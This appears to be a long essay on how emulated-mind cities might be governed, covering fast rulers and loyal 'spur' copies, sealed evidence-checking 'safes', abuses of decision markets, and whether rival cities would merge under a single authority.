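Hanson expects managers to run faster than the people they manage, and so to supervise more of them. Suppose a ruler works 12 hours a day and, at the typical citizen's speed, takes an hour to check one department's daily work. He can check 12 departments a day at that speed, and 120 at ten times that speed, which is ten thousand times human speed. The slower ruler would need about ten deputies to check all 120, and those deputies would be well placed to hide things from him.

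The extra speed costs only as much as running ten workers, so any rich clan could afford an equally fast planner. Speed therefore gives a ruler a lasting advantage only if he can also limit how fast others run, for example by controlling who gets hardware.

A faster ruler would also reach retirement sooner. Hanson expects emulations to become inflexible with experience and to retire within a few subjective centuries. At ten thousand times human speed, three centuries pass in 11 days. The ruler could hand power to a copy of himself archived in his prime, so his opponents would never get the opportunity that a human dictator's death gives them. But a copy archived on his first day in office would know nothing of the three centuries since, and the old ruler would have to be willing to step aside for it.

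### Spurs in trusted posts

Human rulers have good reason to fear able deputies. In *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, the political scientist Scott Gehlbach describes a model in which a ruler decides whether to recruit a deputy who may later attempt a coup. An incompetent ruler, or one whose office is very lucrative, may do best with no deputy. Gehlbach's example is Idi Amin, who often served as his own defence minister. Most dictators choose a deputy of middling competence, as Stalin did with Molotov. Only a very able ruler, such as Atatürk, can risk appointing a very able deputy.

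A ruler also has to pay for loyalty. Suppose an official can take a bribe of 1,000 with a one in five chance of losing his post. He will stay honest only if the post is worth at least 5,000 more to him than his next best job and he trusts the ruler to keep rewarding him. According to *Local Politics in Nations and Empires* (2024), because such long-term promises must be credible, a state's central leadership can resemble a community that specialises in maintaining trust over great distances. A ruler who depends on such a community can't easily cheat its members.

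He wouldn't need to make such promises to a spur, because it was the ruler himself an hour ago, wants what he wants, and expects to end that evening. Spurs would therefore make good guards, auditors and keepers of keys. They would be less useful for running a pumping station, because they would have a politician's skills and wouldn't last long enough to learn the job. The ruler would still need engineers from other clans, and those clans would resent a government that kept its best posts for copies of one man.

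A spur might also rebel. Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo (2025) observe in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of Autocracy* that economists who study bosses and subordinates usually take for granted who the boss is, which nobody can do in a dictatorship. Who is in charge is even less certain between copies, because the spur of a man who seized power from his superiors has the same ambition and knows the same passwords. Hanson expects most spurs to accept their ending calmly, but a usurper's spurs may be an exception.

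A ruler could use simulations to keep officials from other clans loyal. Hanson expects emulations to agree to spend some time in simulations that they can't tell from reality, and he thinks they will be especially loyal in unusual situations because they will suspect a test. Suppose an official gains 300 by joining a real coup but loses a post worth 100 if the invitation turns out to be a test. If half of all invitations are tests, he gains 100 on average by joining. If nine in ten are tests, he loses 60 on average, and a real conspirator will struggle to recruit anybody. The ruler would have to pay emulations to play the conspirators in each test, but he could concentrate the tests on the few posts from which a coup could succeed.

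### What a safe can prove

Hanson explains the idea in Overcoming Bias' *Bits Of Secrets*, where he calls the safe a box. Suppose a ruler asks the council for emergency powers because, he says, a cooling firm plans to shut down the city centre. He won't name his informant. A sceptical councillor could agree to the following procedure:

1. An operator copies the ruler and the councillor and puts both copies in an isolated computer, with access to a standard set of information sources.
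2. The ruler's copy presents the evidence, and the councillor's copy questions him about it.
3. After a fixed time, the councillor's copy answers yes or no.
4. The operator erases everything in the computer, and the two originals learn only the answer.

The conversation's length is fixed because a long conversation would be a clue. Nobody outside may see which sources the copies consulted, since a recently used file might open faster and reveal what they read. The ruler's copy could also announce that the ruler has arranged to hurt the councillor unless the answer is yes. To prevent this, Hanson suggests adding an independent judge who is hard to hurt and can make the computer return "void" if he suspects a threat.

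If all this works, the councillor learns that she would have agreed with the ruler if she had seen what he showed her copy, which is more assurance than any human ruler can offer. Other members of her clan would trust the answer almost as much as she does, so a safe with one member of each of a thousand clans could reassure a trillion citizens. To save money, Hanson suggests letting people bet on each safe's result and running only a small percentage of the safes.

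A safe's answer doesn't show that the evidence is genuine. A ruler whose spurs keep the city's records could forge a convincing file. Hanson notes that safes would make it easier for people to deceive themselves, so questioning a copy of the ruler may not help. For example, a spur could arrange a rival's arrest and end without reporting back, and the ruler's copy would then enter the safe not knowing about the crime. A safe also can't bind the ruler to anything, since he can mean well when the operator copies him and change his mind a month later.

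Everyone also has to trust the computer. If the ruler owned it, he could forge the answer, or keep the councillor's copy and interrogate it about her allies. Even if nobody tampers with the safe, using it too often can reveal secrets, because twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one informant among a million citizens. A ruler can use this risk as a respectable excuse for refusing further questions.

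It therefore matters a great deal who can demand a safe. If only the ruler can propose one, he will do so when the evidence favours him. Hanson imagines a politician proving his good intentions by letting a jury of voters watch everything he has done for months. A charter could make that compulsory, with jurors drawn by lot and a judge from another city. The ruler would then have to govern knowing that a jury might see everything he did, though his spurs could still do things he never learned about.

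### Advisory and binding markets

*Securities Based Decision Markets* describes a decision market as forecasts for each option plus a rule that turns them into a decision. An advisory market has only the forecasts, and the ruler decides what to do with them.

A decision market would address one of autocracy's main weaknesses. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* argues that dictators' disastrous decisions, such as Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union, typically happen when the leadership miscalculates and better-informed subordinates have no institutional means of stopping it. In the paper's model, repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. A general who would never openly contradict the ruler could still sell shares that pay out if the war goes well. The ruler would learn of his mistake, though his subordinates would be no more able to stop him than before. If each big decision would otherwise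 carry a one in ten chance of bringing him down, he would have a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten of them. If the market halved that risk, his chance would rise to 60 per cent.

A ruler could also open a market on whether he would still be in office next month if he arrested the head of a rival clan. Traders who knew which rivals were dangerous would make money by betting, and he would learn from the prices.

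Public forecasts would embarrass a ruler who ignored them, as they embarrass a manager who misses a deadline. He could avoid this by letting only approved officials trade, but he would lose everyone else's knowledge. An Overcoming Bias post on governance claims that leaders of organisations coordinate to block reforms that would hold them to account, but don't mind reforms that merely make governance more popular or participatory. The post offers no data, but it gives a reason to expect rulers to welcome advisory markets and resist binding ones.

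A ruler who keeps the final say gets worse advice from decision markets, because traders will price in whatever his choice would reveal about his private knowledge.

Binding decision markets take decisions away from a ruler, but they can also put a ruler in power. Suppose somebody proposes making the head of the cooling works dictator for a year. He would finish the new mains quickly, so forecast profit for the coming month rises from 0.60 to 0.63. A city bound to that measure would appoint him, and by the time he became oppressive, nobody could reverse the decision through the market. A founding charter could forbid proposals that change the form of government, but somebody would have to decide which proposals do that.

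### Powers that remain in somebody's hands

*Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* observes that a few parties may determine the exact form of a futarchy decision and the values built into it, even if the members approve it in a routine vote. Someone who controlled enough of these choices could rule a city without abolishing its markets or auctions.

| Power | How a ruler could abuse it | Possible safeguard | Weakness |
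|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the outcome measure | Counts his own clan's income as the city's | Write the measure into the charter and require most clans to agree to any change | A bad measure becomes as hard to change as a good one |
| Admitting proposals | Keeps his rivals' ideas off the list | Let any clan list a proposal if it pays a deposit | Threats and padded contracts get in too |
| Paying the subsidy | Starves markets that might embarrass him | Set each subsidy by a fixed formula | A clan can file proposals only it understands and collect the subsidies by trading |
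| Measuring the result | Reports a false figure | Use the middle one of three auditors' figures | He needs to corrupt only two of them |
| Writing the auction rules | Leaves out bid terms that his rivals need | Choose the rules by decision market | Whoever controls that market controls the rules |
| Seeing sealed bids | Passes them to his own clan | Have bidders encrypt their bids until the deadline | He can spy on the hardware that runs the bidders |
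| Enforcing the verdict | Ignores a decision he dislikes | Divide the guards among many clans | The clans may make a deal with him |

Cutting a market's liquidity is probably the hardest abuse to notice, because the market stays open. If the ruler lowers the market maker's liquidity parameter $b$ from 10,000 to 100, a trader who knows the true chance is 60 per cent can expect to earn only about 2 dollars by correcting a price of 50. Someone who wants to push the price up by the same ten points needs only 22 dollars.

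Whoever measures the result can profit by trading on it. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) gives the example of a congressional staffer who may know more than the public about a coming vote and can also influence it. An emulation city's treasurer would be in a similar position. If his clan held 100,000 adoption shares and he could raise reported revenue from 0.58 to 0.63 by delaying a bill, the clan would gain 5,000 dollars. Banning the treasurer from trading would do little if his clan could trade for him.

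Researchers have proposed ways to rely less on measuring the final result. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes paying experts to forecast observable stand-ins for the consequences of each option. Their pay then doesn't depend on which option the city picks, so the city no longer has to choose a seemingly worse option now and then to keep them honest. But whoever selects the stand-ins gains much of the power that the treasurer loses. *Carroll Mechanisms* discusses markets that settle without anyone checking the outcome, and concludes that traders will be truthful in them only if they all start from the same beliefs before receiving private information. Members of one clan come close to meeting this condition, but members of rival clans don't, and a city would most need a neutral result when its clans disagreed.

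Hanson concedes in his post on city auctions that officials could still leak secret bids and bias the auction rules. But he writes on Overcoming Bias that the system "still seems far less corruptible than today's system", meaning zoning boards and utility regulators, and that futarchy could remove even more opportunities for corruption. He gives no evidence for the comparison, but there is a good argument for it. A zoning board uses its discretion in every case, so a developer has a reason to bribe it each time. An auction applies one set of rules to all the bids, and anyone who sees the bids afterwards can check the result by rerunning the calculation.

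The comparison is less favourable if one person controls the auction. A biased auction rule affects the whole city, whereas a corrupt zoning board can spoil only its own district. Leaks could also do more damage, because a ruler who passed the other bids to his clan would let it bid under two names without risk. Using several competing calculators, as Hanson suggests, makes it harder for one of them to hide a better layout, but gives the ruler more people he could bribe to leak bids. If each of ten calculators had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking, the chance that at least one did would be nearly 10 per cent.

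Every safeguard in the table depends on enforcement. Hanson warns in *Rules*, his chapter on law, that clans may form even more effective coalitions than families do, so emulation law may have to try harder to insulate verdicts from politics. He also describes police spurs, which would work much like the forgetful inspectors that Bostrom and Shulman imagine. These spurs could search a ruler's records as easily as a citizen's. But if the ruler appoints the police, he can search everyone in the city while assuring them that their privacy is intact.

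### Leaving, retaliating and buying the city

Even if a ruler controls the safeguards inside a city, his opponents can leave by sending themselves elsewhere as data. But they can't be sure that no copy stays behind, and the ruler could hold one hostage. Clans could store backups in other cities before any quarrel began, but these wouldn't help the hostage.

Leaving also costs money. Because doubling a city's size raises productivity by 10 per cent, a clan earning 10 per cent more than its running costs would lose its whole margin by moving to a city half the size, if pay followed output and costs stayed the same. Cheaper rent would make up part of the loss, but the ruler of the largest city could still govern fairly badly before clans would gain by leaving.

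If a clan left the city, a single ruler could replace its workers with copies of those who stayed, so he might lose only the skills in which the departing clan was better. He would have more to fear from investors. Suppose outsiders paid for all the new hardware in a city that doubled every month. If they stopped while rival cities kept doubling, the city's size relative to its rivals would halve in a month and fall to an eighth in three. A ruler who had saved enough of his own revenue could keep building without outside investors.

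Rival cities could also punish the ruler through his clan. Since clans are liable for their members, and the leading clans would probably have members in every large city, citizens he robbed could sue his clan elsewhere. If he took 10 million and courts in other cities awarded his victims 30 million, his clan would have a strong reason to make him stop. This threat works only if those courts will hear the claims. Even then, a clan that expected to control the whole city permanently might decide that the damages were worth paying.

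Somebody could also buy the city. Hanson expects the emulation economy to be more open to hostile takeovers than ours. Suppose a city's voting shares are worth 80 in total under a bad ruler but would be worth 120 under a good one. A buyer could offer 100 for them, replace the ruler and gain 20. Small shareholders who expect the takeover to succeed might refuse to sell, because their shares would then be worth more than the offer. A charter could solve this by letting a buyer who holds a majority of the shares force the other shareholders to sell at the same price.

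Making the ruler leave is the harder problem. When an investor buys a company, the country's courts can remove the old managers. An independent city-state has no court above it, and its ruler controls the guards and the share register. The buyer could pay him to go. If the city were worth 120 to the buyer, and the shareholders accepted 85 and the ruler 25, the buyer would still gain 10. But such payments would give ambitious people a reason to seize cities in order to sell them.

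## Whether separate cities would merge under one authority

Hanson suspects that governments would grow larger if they were better run. In Overcoming Bias' *Futarchy Futurism*, from around December 2024, he imagines decision markets becoming as common as cost accounting or randomised trials. An organisation stops growing when the difficulty of running it outweighs the gains from being larger. If decision markets made organisations easier to run, firms and governments should grow, and Hanson thinks this might lead to bigger alliances of nations "or even a world government". He doesn't estimate how much the markets would help, and there have been too few trials so far to do so.

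A reader of the post adds that markets on large decisions attract more trading, so large organisations would get better advice than small ones and people would entrust more decisions to them. If a city ten times the size can afford ten times the subsidy for its markets, a discovery that earns a trader 20 dollars in the small city earns about 200 in the large one. If the research costs her 100 dollars, she will do it only for the large city.

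Better advice from decision markets is a fairly weak reason to merge. Ten small cities that all want to know whether a new cooling fluid is safe can sponsor one market together and stay independent. If each city has its own question, such as whether to build a main for one district, merging hardly helps, because the main is worth no more under a big government than under a small one. Merging improves advice mainly on decisions that a larger government would make for everybody at once, such as how to defend itself. According to the reader, organisations with unusual cultures are also likely to get worse advice. A city whose customs differed from its neighbours' couldn't rely on their forecasts, so it might feel pressure to conform long before it felt pressure to merge.

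### How far lower costs would enlarge a city

A toy model shows how much better government would have to become before one authority made sense. Let the value that each member gets from a polity of $n$ members be

$$v(n) = a \ln n - c\,n.$$

The first term represents the gains from size, which grow more and more slowly, and the second represents the costs, such as supervising more officials and satisfying more factions. Value per member rises with size as long as $a/n$ exceeds $c$, so the best size is $a/c$, and halving $c$ doubles the best size. The formula is only an illustration, and nobody has measured $a$ or $c$ for any city.

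With $n$ in billions, $a$ at 100 and a world population of a trillion, the results are:

| Cost $c$ | Best size (billions) | Number of polities | Value per member at best size | Value per member under one authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 361 | −309 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 5 | 430 | 191 |
| 0.2 | 500 | 2 | 521 | 491 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 1 | 591 | 591 |

Halving the cost of size reduces the number of polities from ten to five. A single authority becomes the best arrangement for its members only when the cost falls to a tenth of its original value, so that $a/c$ reaches the whole population. But its value to each member, shown in the last column, comes close to that of the best arrangement before then. When $c$ is 0.2, a single authority is worth only 6 per cent less to each member than two rival ones, and some other advantage, such as an end to war, could easily make up the difference.

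Payments between polities would also make them merge sooner. At a cost of 0.125, the best size for a polity is 800 billion. If a polity of that size admitted the remaining 200 billion, its members would lose about 3 each and the newcomers would gain about 61 each, so the newcomers could pay for admission. With such payments, a single authority becomes worthwhile once the best size passes about 72 per cent of the population.

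Population growth works against merging. If the emulation population doubles every month along with the economy, and $c$ stays the same, the number of best-sized polities doubles too. Halving the cost of size would then offset only one month's growth, so a single authority would last only if government kept lowering that cost as fast as the population grew.

The model probably overstates the burden of size, because it counts every new member equally. A billion more copies of one person would add few new opinions. If the burden comes mostly from disagreement rather than from numbers, a city could keep doubling without needing to split.

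### Why nations stay separate

Economists who study borders also treat disagreement as central. In *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997), Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore weigh the savings of large countries against the difficulty of governing people who want different things. In *The Economics of Political Borders* (2012), Spolaore explains that courts, defence and many other government services have large fixed costs, so they cost less per head when more people pay for them. Smaller countries tend to spend a larger share of their income on government. If only these savings mattered, a single world government would be most efficient. But everybody in a state lives under the same laws and foreign policy, and larger states usually include people with more varied wishes.

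Spolaore illustrates this with three equal regions called North, Centre and South. If an independent government has a fixed cost of 30 per person, a union of the three regions needs only one government, so each person pays 10 and saves 20. In a union, Centre's preferred government wins the vote because it lies between the other two, and each person in North and South loses, say, 25 by living under it. The union therefore leaves each person in Centre 20 better off and each person in North and South 5 worse off. The three regions gain in total, but North and South vote to leave.

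If $k$ is the fixed cost per person and $h$ is the loss from living under a distant government, a union is efficient when $h$ is at most $k$, but it survives a vote only when $h$ is at most two-thirds of $k$. Between those limits, voters break up efficient unions. The 1997 paper concludes that democratisation leads to secessions and, without a suitable scheme of transfers, to too many countries.

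Under the scheme in the example, Centre's residents pay 16.7 each, North's and South's receive 8.3 each, and everyone is 3.3 better off than under independence. But borders are harder to change than taxes, so once North and South have joined, Centre can stop paying. As an example of a remedy, Spolaore cites the 1971 treaty between Italy and Austria over the German-speaking province of Bolzano, which promised the province more autonomy and sent disputes to the International Court of Justice. A small city could ask for a similar guarantee before joining a federation, but not before joining a world authority, because there would be no outside party to enforce it.

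Voters do not always decide borders. A ruler who keeps leftover taxes gains from merging the three regions, no matter how much North and South dislike it, because he pays for one government instead of three. Spolaore reports that dictators who need the support of less than half the population tend to build states too large for their subjects' good.

An emulation city that maximises profit is in much the same position as that ruler. Two cities competing for the same tenants might each have 100, who each pay 45 in rent and cost 40 to serve, for a profit of 500 per city. If the cities merge and raise the rent to 60, a tenth of the tenants might be unable to pay and shut down, but the other 180 would bring in a profit of 3,600. A decision market tied to profit would approve the merger. While other cities remain, tenants can move to them, which limits the rent. The gain from merging is therefore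 largest when only two cities are left, which is also when a merger harms residents most.

Alesina and Spolaore's 1997 paper finds that the number of countries rises with economic integration, because a small country that can sell anywhere has a large market without a large territory. In *What's Happening to the Number and Size of Nations?*, they describe this link between economic integration and political disintegration as central to their later work. The United Nations had 51 members in 1946 and 193 in January 2012, though the end of empires accounts for part of the increase.

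Much of the trade between emulation cities would consist of trained minds and designs, which travel as data, so a small city could hire the best copies from anywhere. That should help small cities survive. However, Spolaore notes that a world of small open states and a world of large closed ones can each sustain themselves. Emulations who feared mind theft might forbid their skilled workers to travel, and a city closed off in this way would need to be large enough to train every kind of worker itself.

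Low diversity between cities favours larger polities. If the same thousand clans live in every city, merging two cities adds few new preferences, whereas merging two nations usually brings in another language and another history. So $h$ would be lower than it is between nations, though not zero, because the Johns in one city would still want that city's revenue spent there.

### The case for a single authority

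Bostrom wants one authority because of what competition could do to uploads, not because of the cost of courts. In his account of human evolution, uploads compete by giving up whatever is unprofitable. Some outsource their arithmetic, their language and eventually their decisions to specialised modules, until perhaps no conscious person remains. Others stay conscious but do only dull work. Uploads who kept time for friendship or music would own a shrinking share of the world.

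A city could tax the outsourcing and subsidise the music. Bostrom objects that selection would then start again among the cities, since those that pursued only output would outgrow the rest. He concludes that only a singleton, which has no competitors, could control this process. He doesn't think citizens could protect these activities by spending their own money on them, because stronger rivals might rob them, their descendants might stop caring, and each would be tempted to leave the expense to others.

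How quickly a restrained city would fall behind depends on how much its policies slow growth. If they slow it from 100 per cent a month to 95, a rival without such policies is 36 per cent larger after a year and 84 per cent larger after two. Hanson thinks the whole era might last only two years, so the city would lose influence but survive. If the policies slow growth to 50 per cent a month, the rival is 32 times as large after one year. Bostrom's argument is strong against protections that slow growth this much, but fairly weak against those that slow it only slightly.

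*Futarchy Futurism* ends with a scenario close to Bostrom's. A world government, or one covering much of the world, adopts decision markets tied to a widely shared sacred goal. Hanson thinks this might be enough to prevent a collapse of civilisation. He polled people on what the goal should be, and one reader objected that the options were often means rather than ends. People want to stop global warming, for example, because of the harm they expect from it, and the markets could be used to judge whether it would cause that harm. A wrong choice of goal would matter more under a world government because no other government would be pursuing a different goal for comparison.

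Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes three ways out of the same kind of competition, instead of one. A world government could ban advantageous but unwanted practices, separate powers could coordinate well enough to ban them jointly, or defence could become so much easier than attack that each place could ignore what its rivals did. Assadi's historical example of such competition is farming, which fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did. Farmers displaced foragers even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased, and nobody had chosen that outcome for humanity.

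Someone who thinks each of the three escapes has a 70 per cent chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, should put the chance that competition decides the future at 34 per cent or more. Bostrom would also count a sufficiently stable alliance as a singleton, so he and Assadi differ over the second escape mostly in what they call it. The third is a real alternative to Bostrom's view, because cities that were safe from attack could restrain themselves without a common authority, even if they became poorer than their rivals.

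Bostrom also points to a long historical trend towards wider political integration, which he thinks would end in a singleton if it continued. In the online discussion *pause at least after unipolarity*, one participant recalls that Bertrand Russell predicted in 1950 that by 2000 the world would see a global war, a world government or a population collapse, none of which happened. The participant suggests that a single power may seem natural partly because centralised solutions are easier to imagine. Another participant still thinks that history tends towards a single power in the long run.

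Russell's failure shows that several armed powers can coexist for fifty years. The typical emulation would make fifty years' worth of decisions in about 18 days, so emulation cities might need to coexist through many such periods.

### Copies with shared aims

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that copying would make a singleton easier to form. He describes a superorganism as a group of related emulations who will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Its leaders could test one copy's loyalties in staged situations, save its state, and staff an army or a police force with billions of identical copies, replacing each one before its values drifted. They could also teach thousands of copies by different methods, keep the best and delete the others, a practice that self-interested emulations would resist. Shulman expects such groups to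 outbid everyone else for hardware in an unregulated market.

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, that shared values are hard to maintain. Evolution has produced close agreement within a single brain, less within a family and much less within a species, and human organisations show the same decline from the team to the nation. A group that keeps restoring one saved mind also gives up innovation. Copies that adapt to different jobs can't easily merge what they have learned, and the mind that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. He also doubts that selecting for more loyalty would be without drawbacks, because people already adapt well to loyal teams, and pushing them further might reduce something else, such as mental agility.

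### What trade can achieve without a common ruler

Hanson thinks that property rights, contracts and trade would deliver most of the gains that Shulman expects from shared aims. An emulation can agree before it is copied that each copy will start with certain resources and will end when it can no longer pay to live. This would select somewhat for people who accept such terms, but far less than a superorganism needs. The city already has to enforce property rights to stop one clan from enslaving another's copies, so enforcing them within a clan would take little extra effort.

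Hanson says that even if closer agreement were worthwhile, it would justify groups somewhat larger than today's, not one that covers the world. The toy model supports this, since a modest fall in the cost of size produces a modest increase in the best size. By the same reasoning, his later suggestion about world government would require decision markets to cut the cost of size by a large factor, and his post doesn't show that they would.

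Contracts are less reliable between cities than within them, because independent cities have no common court. Nations today trade a great deal without one, since a government that cheats loses future business. That works as long as both sides expect to keep trading, so it gives no protection against a partner planning to destroy the other city.

### War between cities

Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could wipe out the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants. Self-interested people would dread a 90 per cent chance of death, but a superorganism would regard it as routine deletion, because it could replace the dead as soon as it built new hardware. In an economy that doubles every month, a city reduced to a tenth of its size would recover in a little over three months.

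The attack makes sense only because the example has just two powers. If one of ten equal cities struck another on these terms, it would destroy its victim but keep only a tenth of its own strength, about 1 per cent of what remained in the world, and the eight bystanders would have the rest. With three cities, the one that stayed out would end up with 91 per cent. Unless an attacker could hit all its rivals at once or capture a great deal of hardware intact, it would do better to wait for another city to start the war. A world of ten cities is much safer from this kind of war than a world of two, and each merger moves the world closer to having two.

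Fast minds would also have more warning of an attack. A missile that flies for half an hour would give the typical emulation about three subjective weeks to prepare a response and send copies to other cities. Troops who travel for ten hours would give it more than a subjective year. This should make defence easier, though it wouldn't help against a bomb that an enemy had already hidden in the cooling system.

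Distance would be much less of an obstacle to one government ruling several cities. A signal takes about an eighth of a second to travel to the far side of the Earth and back, so a fast official could get an answer from the most distant city in a little over two subjective minutes.

A city might also gain power over the others without fighting. Shulman argues that when economies double within weeks, a large advantage in growth could quickly give one nation most of the world's economic and military power. If one of ten equal cities doubles every 20 days while the other nine take 30, it has 47 per cent of the world's output after 180 days and 88 per cent after 360, and could then disarm the others.

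This requires the other nine cities to do nothing for a year. Shulman thinks nations that had restricted superorganisms might drop their restrictions to avoid falling behind. In that case, the cities would stay independent but become alike. Engineers running at a thousand times human speed could study a rival's public methods for a subjective year in about nine hours. An open practice such as government by decision market would therefore give a city only a short lead, while a trained mind that a clan refused to sell could give it a longer one.

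Outside threats have often held unions together. Spolaore quotes Machiavelli's view that republics usually become disunited through idleness and peace, and that fear and war unite them. In a version of the three-region example in which North and South fight Centre for independence, their chance of winning is

$$p = \frac{h/k - 2/3}{h/k - 1/3}.$$

With $h$ at 25 and $k$ at 30, the rebels have a one in three chance. The fixed cost $k$ includes defence against foreigners. If the foreign threat disappears and $k$ falls to 25, their chance rises to one in two, because each region saves less by staying.

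Foreign threats are one of the main forces that might unite the cities, and a world authority would no longer face any. Shulman's answer would be that a ruling superorganism could keep the world united through surveillance, by assigning a trusted copy to watch each of the other residents. It could use that power to enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. Without monitoring on roughly that scale, a united world of emulations would probably break up again.

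### Treaties, and a rule against mergers

Cities could try to stay separate and avoid war by signing treaties. Shulman describes how two states that distrust each other might enforce one. Copies from both sides would form a joint inspection team inside a program whose code everyone could read. They would watch the same sensory feeds and could send only public messages too short to hide codes. Regularly resetting the team to a saved state would keep it from accumulating military secrets, and any member could raise the alarm if the others cheated. Hanson proposes a similar sealed safe for politicians, but Shulman's inspectors would go out and examine a whole country.

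Such treaties could either preserve the separate cities or begin to unite them. Shulman says that scaling up the protocol could integrate many superorganisms into a singleton. Spolaore, in his work with Alesina, describes the opposite effect. When international law protects small states better, they need less defence, so large states break up. The total number of wars may even rise. Five cities make 10 pairs that could fight, and ten cities make 45. If better law cut each pair's chance of war from 4 per cent to 1 per cent, but the number of cities went from five to ten, the expected number of wars would rise from 0.40 to 0.45. Those wars would probably be smaller, which matters more when a larger war would kill 90 per cent of a city.

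Rivalry might keep the cities separate even without a treaty. If three of ten equal cities united, the other seven would have reason to ally against them. But an alliance of seven cities with a joint army would have most of what it needs to become a single state, and it might not dissolve after winning.

The cities could instead agree on a rule against mergers, for example that no city may hold more than a fifth of the world's hardware. A faster-growing city could break this rule without merging. The city in the earlier example, which doubled every 20 days while nine others took 30, would pass one-fifth in about 70 days. The enforcers would then have to halt its growth, and its customers elsewhere would object. A coalition of clans could also take control of several cities while leaving their governments formally separate.

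Small breaches would be the hardest to punish. If two cities merged, a war to separate them might harm each of the other cities five times as much as tolerating the merger, so they would probably tolerate it. After they had tolerated a few more mergers, the merged city would be as strong as all its remaining opponents together.

Relying on an enforcer to prevent mergers raises a more basic objection. *Superintelligence 18*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, covers his chapter on multipolar outcomes, in which several powers share the world. One participant proposed a legal order for groups of copies and assumed a monopoly of force to uphold it. Another replied that any system becomes feasible once somebody assumes such a monopoly, and that asking where it comes from leads back to a singleton. The same objection applies to a rule against mergers, because a body that can break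 up any union of cities can defeat any single city and therefore impose other rules.

Under Bostrom's broad definition of a singleton, the objection is almost true by definition, but he also says that a singleton could be a minimal structure that hardly affected anyone's life. Cities that wanted to stay independent would care less about whether the enforcing body counted as a singleton than about who commanded its forces. If each city kept command of its own forces, the body couldn't start taxing or governing the cities, but it also couldn't stop a merger that most of them wanted. If the body had its own army, it could stop that merger, but nobody could stop it from taxing or governing the cities.

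A middle course would be an enforcer like Genoa's podestà, weaker than any single city and paid only if all the cities were still independent at the end of its term. But this would require the cities to be roughly equal in strength. If two cities started out equal, and one doubled in size every 20 days and the other every 30, the first would be twice as large as the second after two months.
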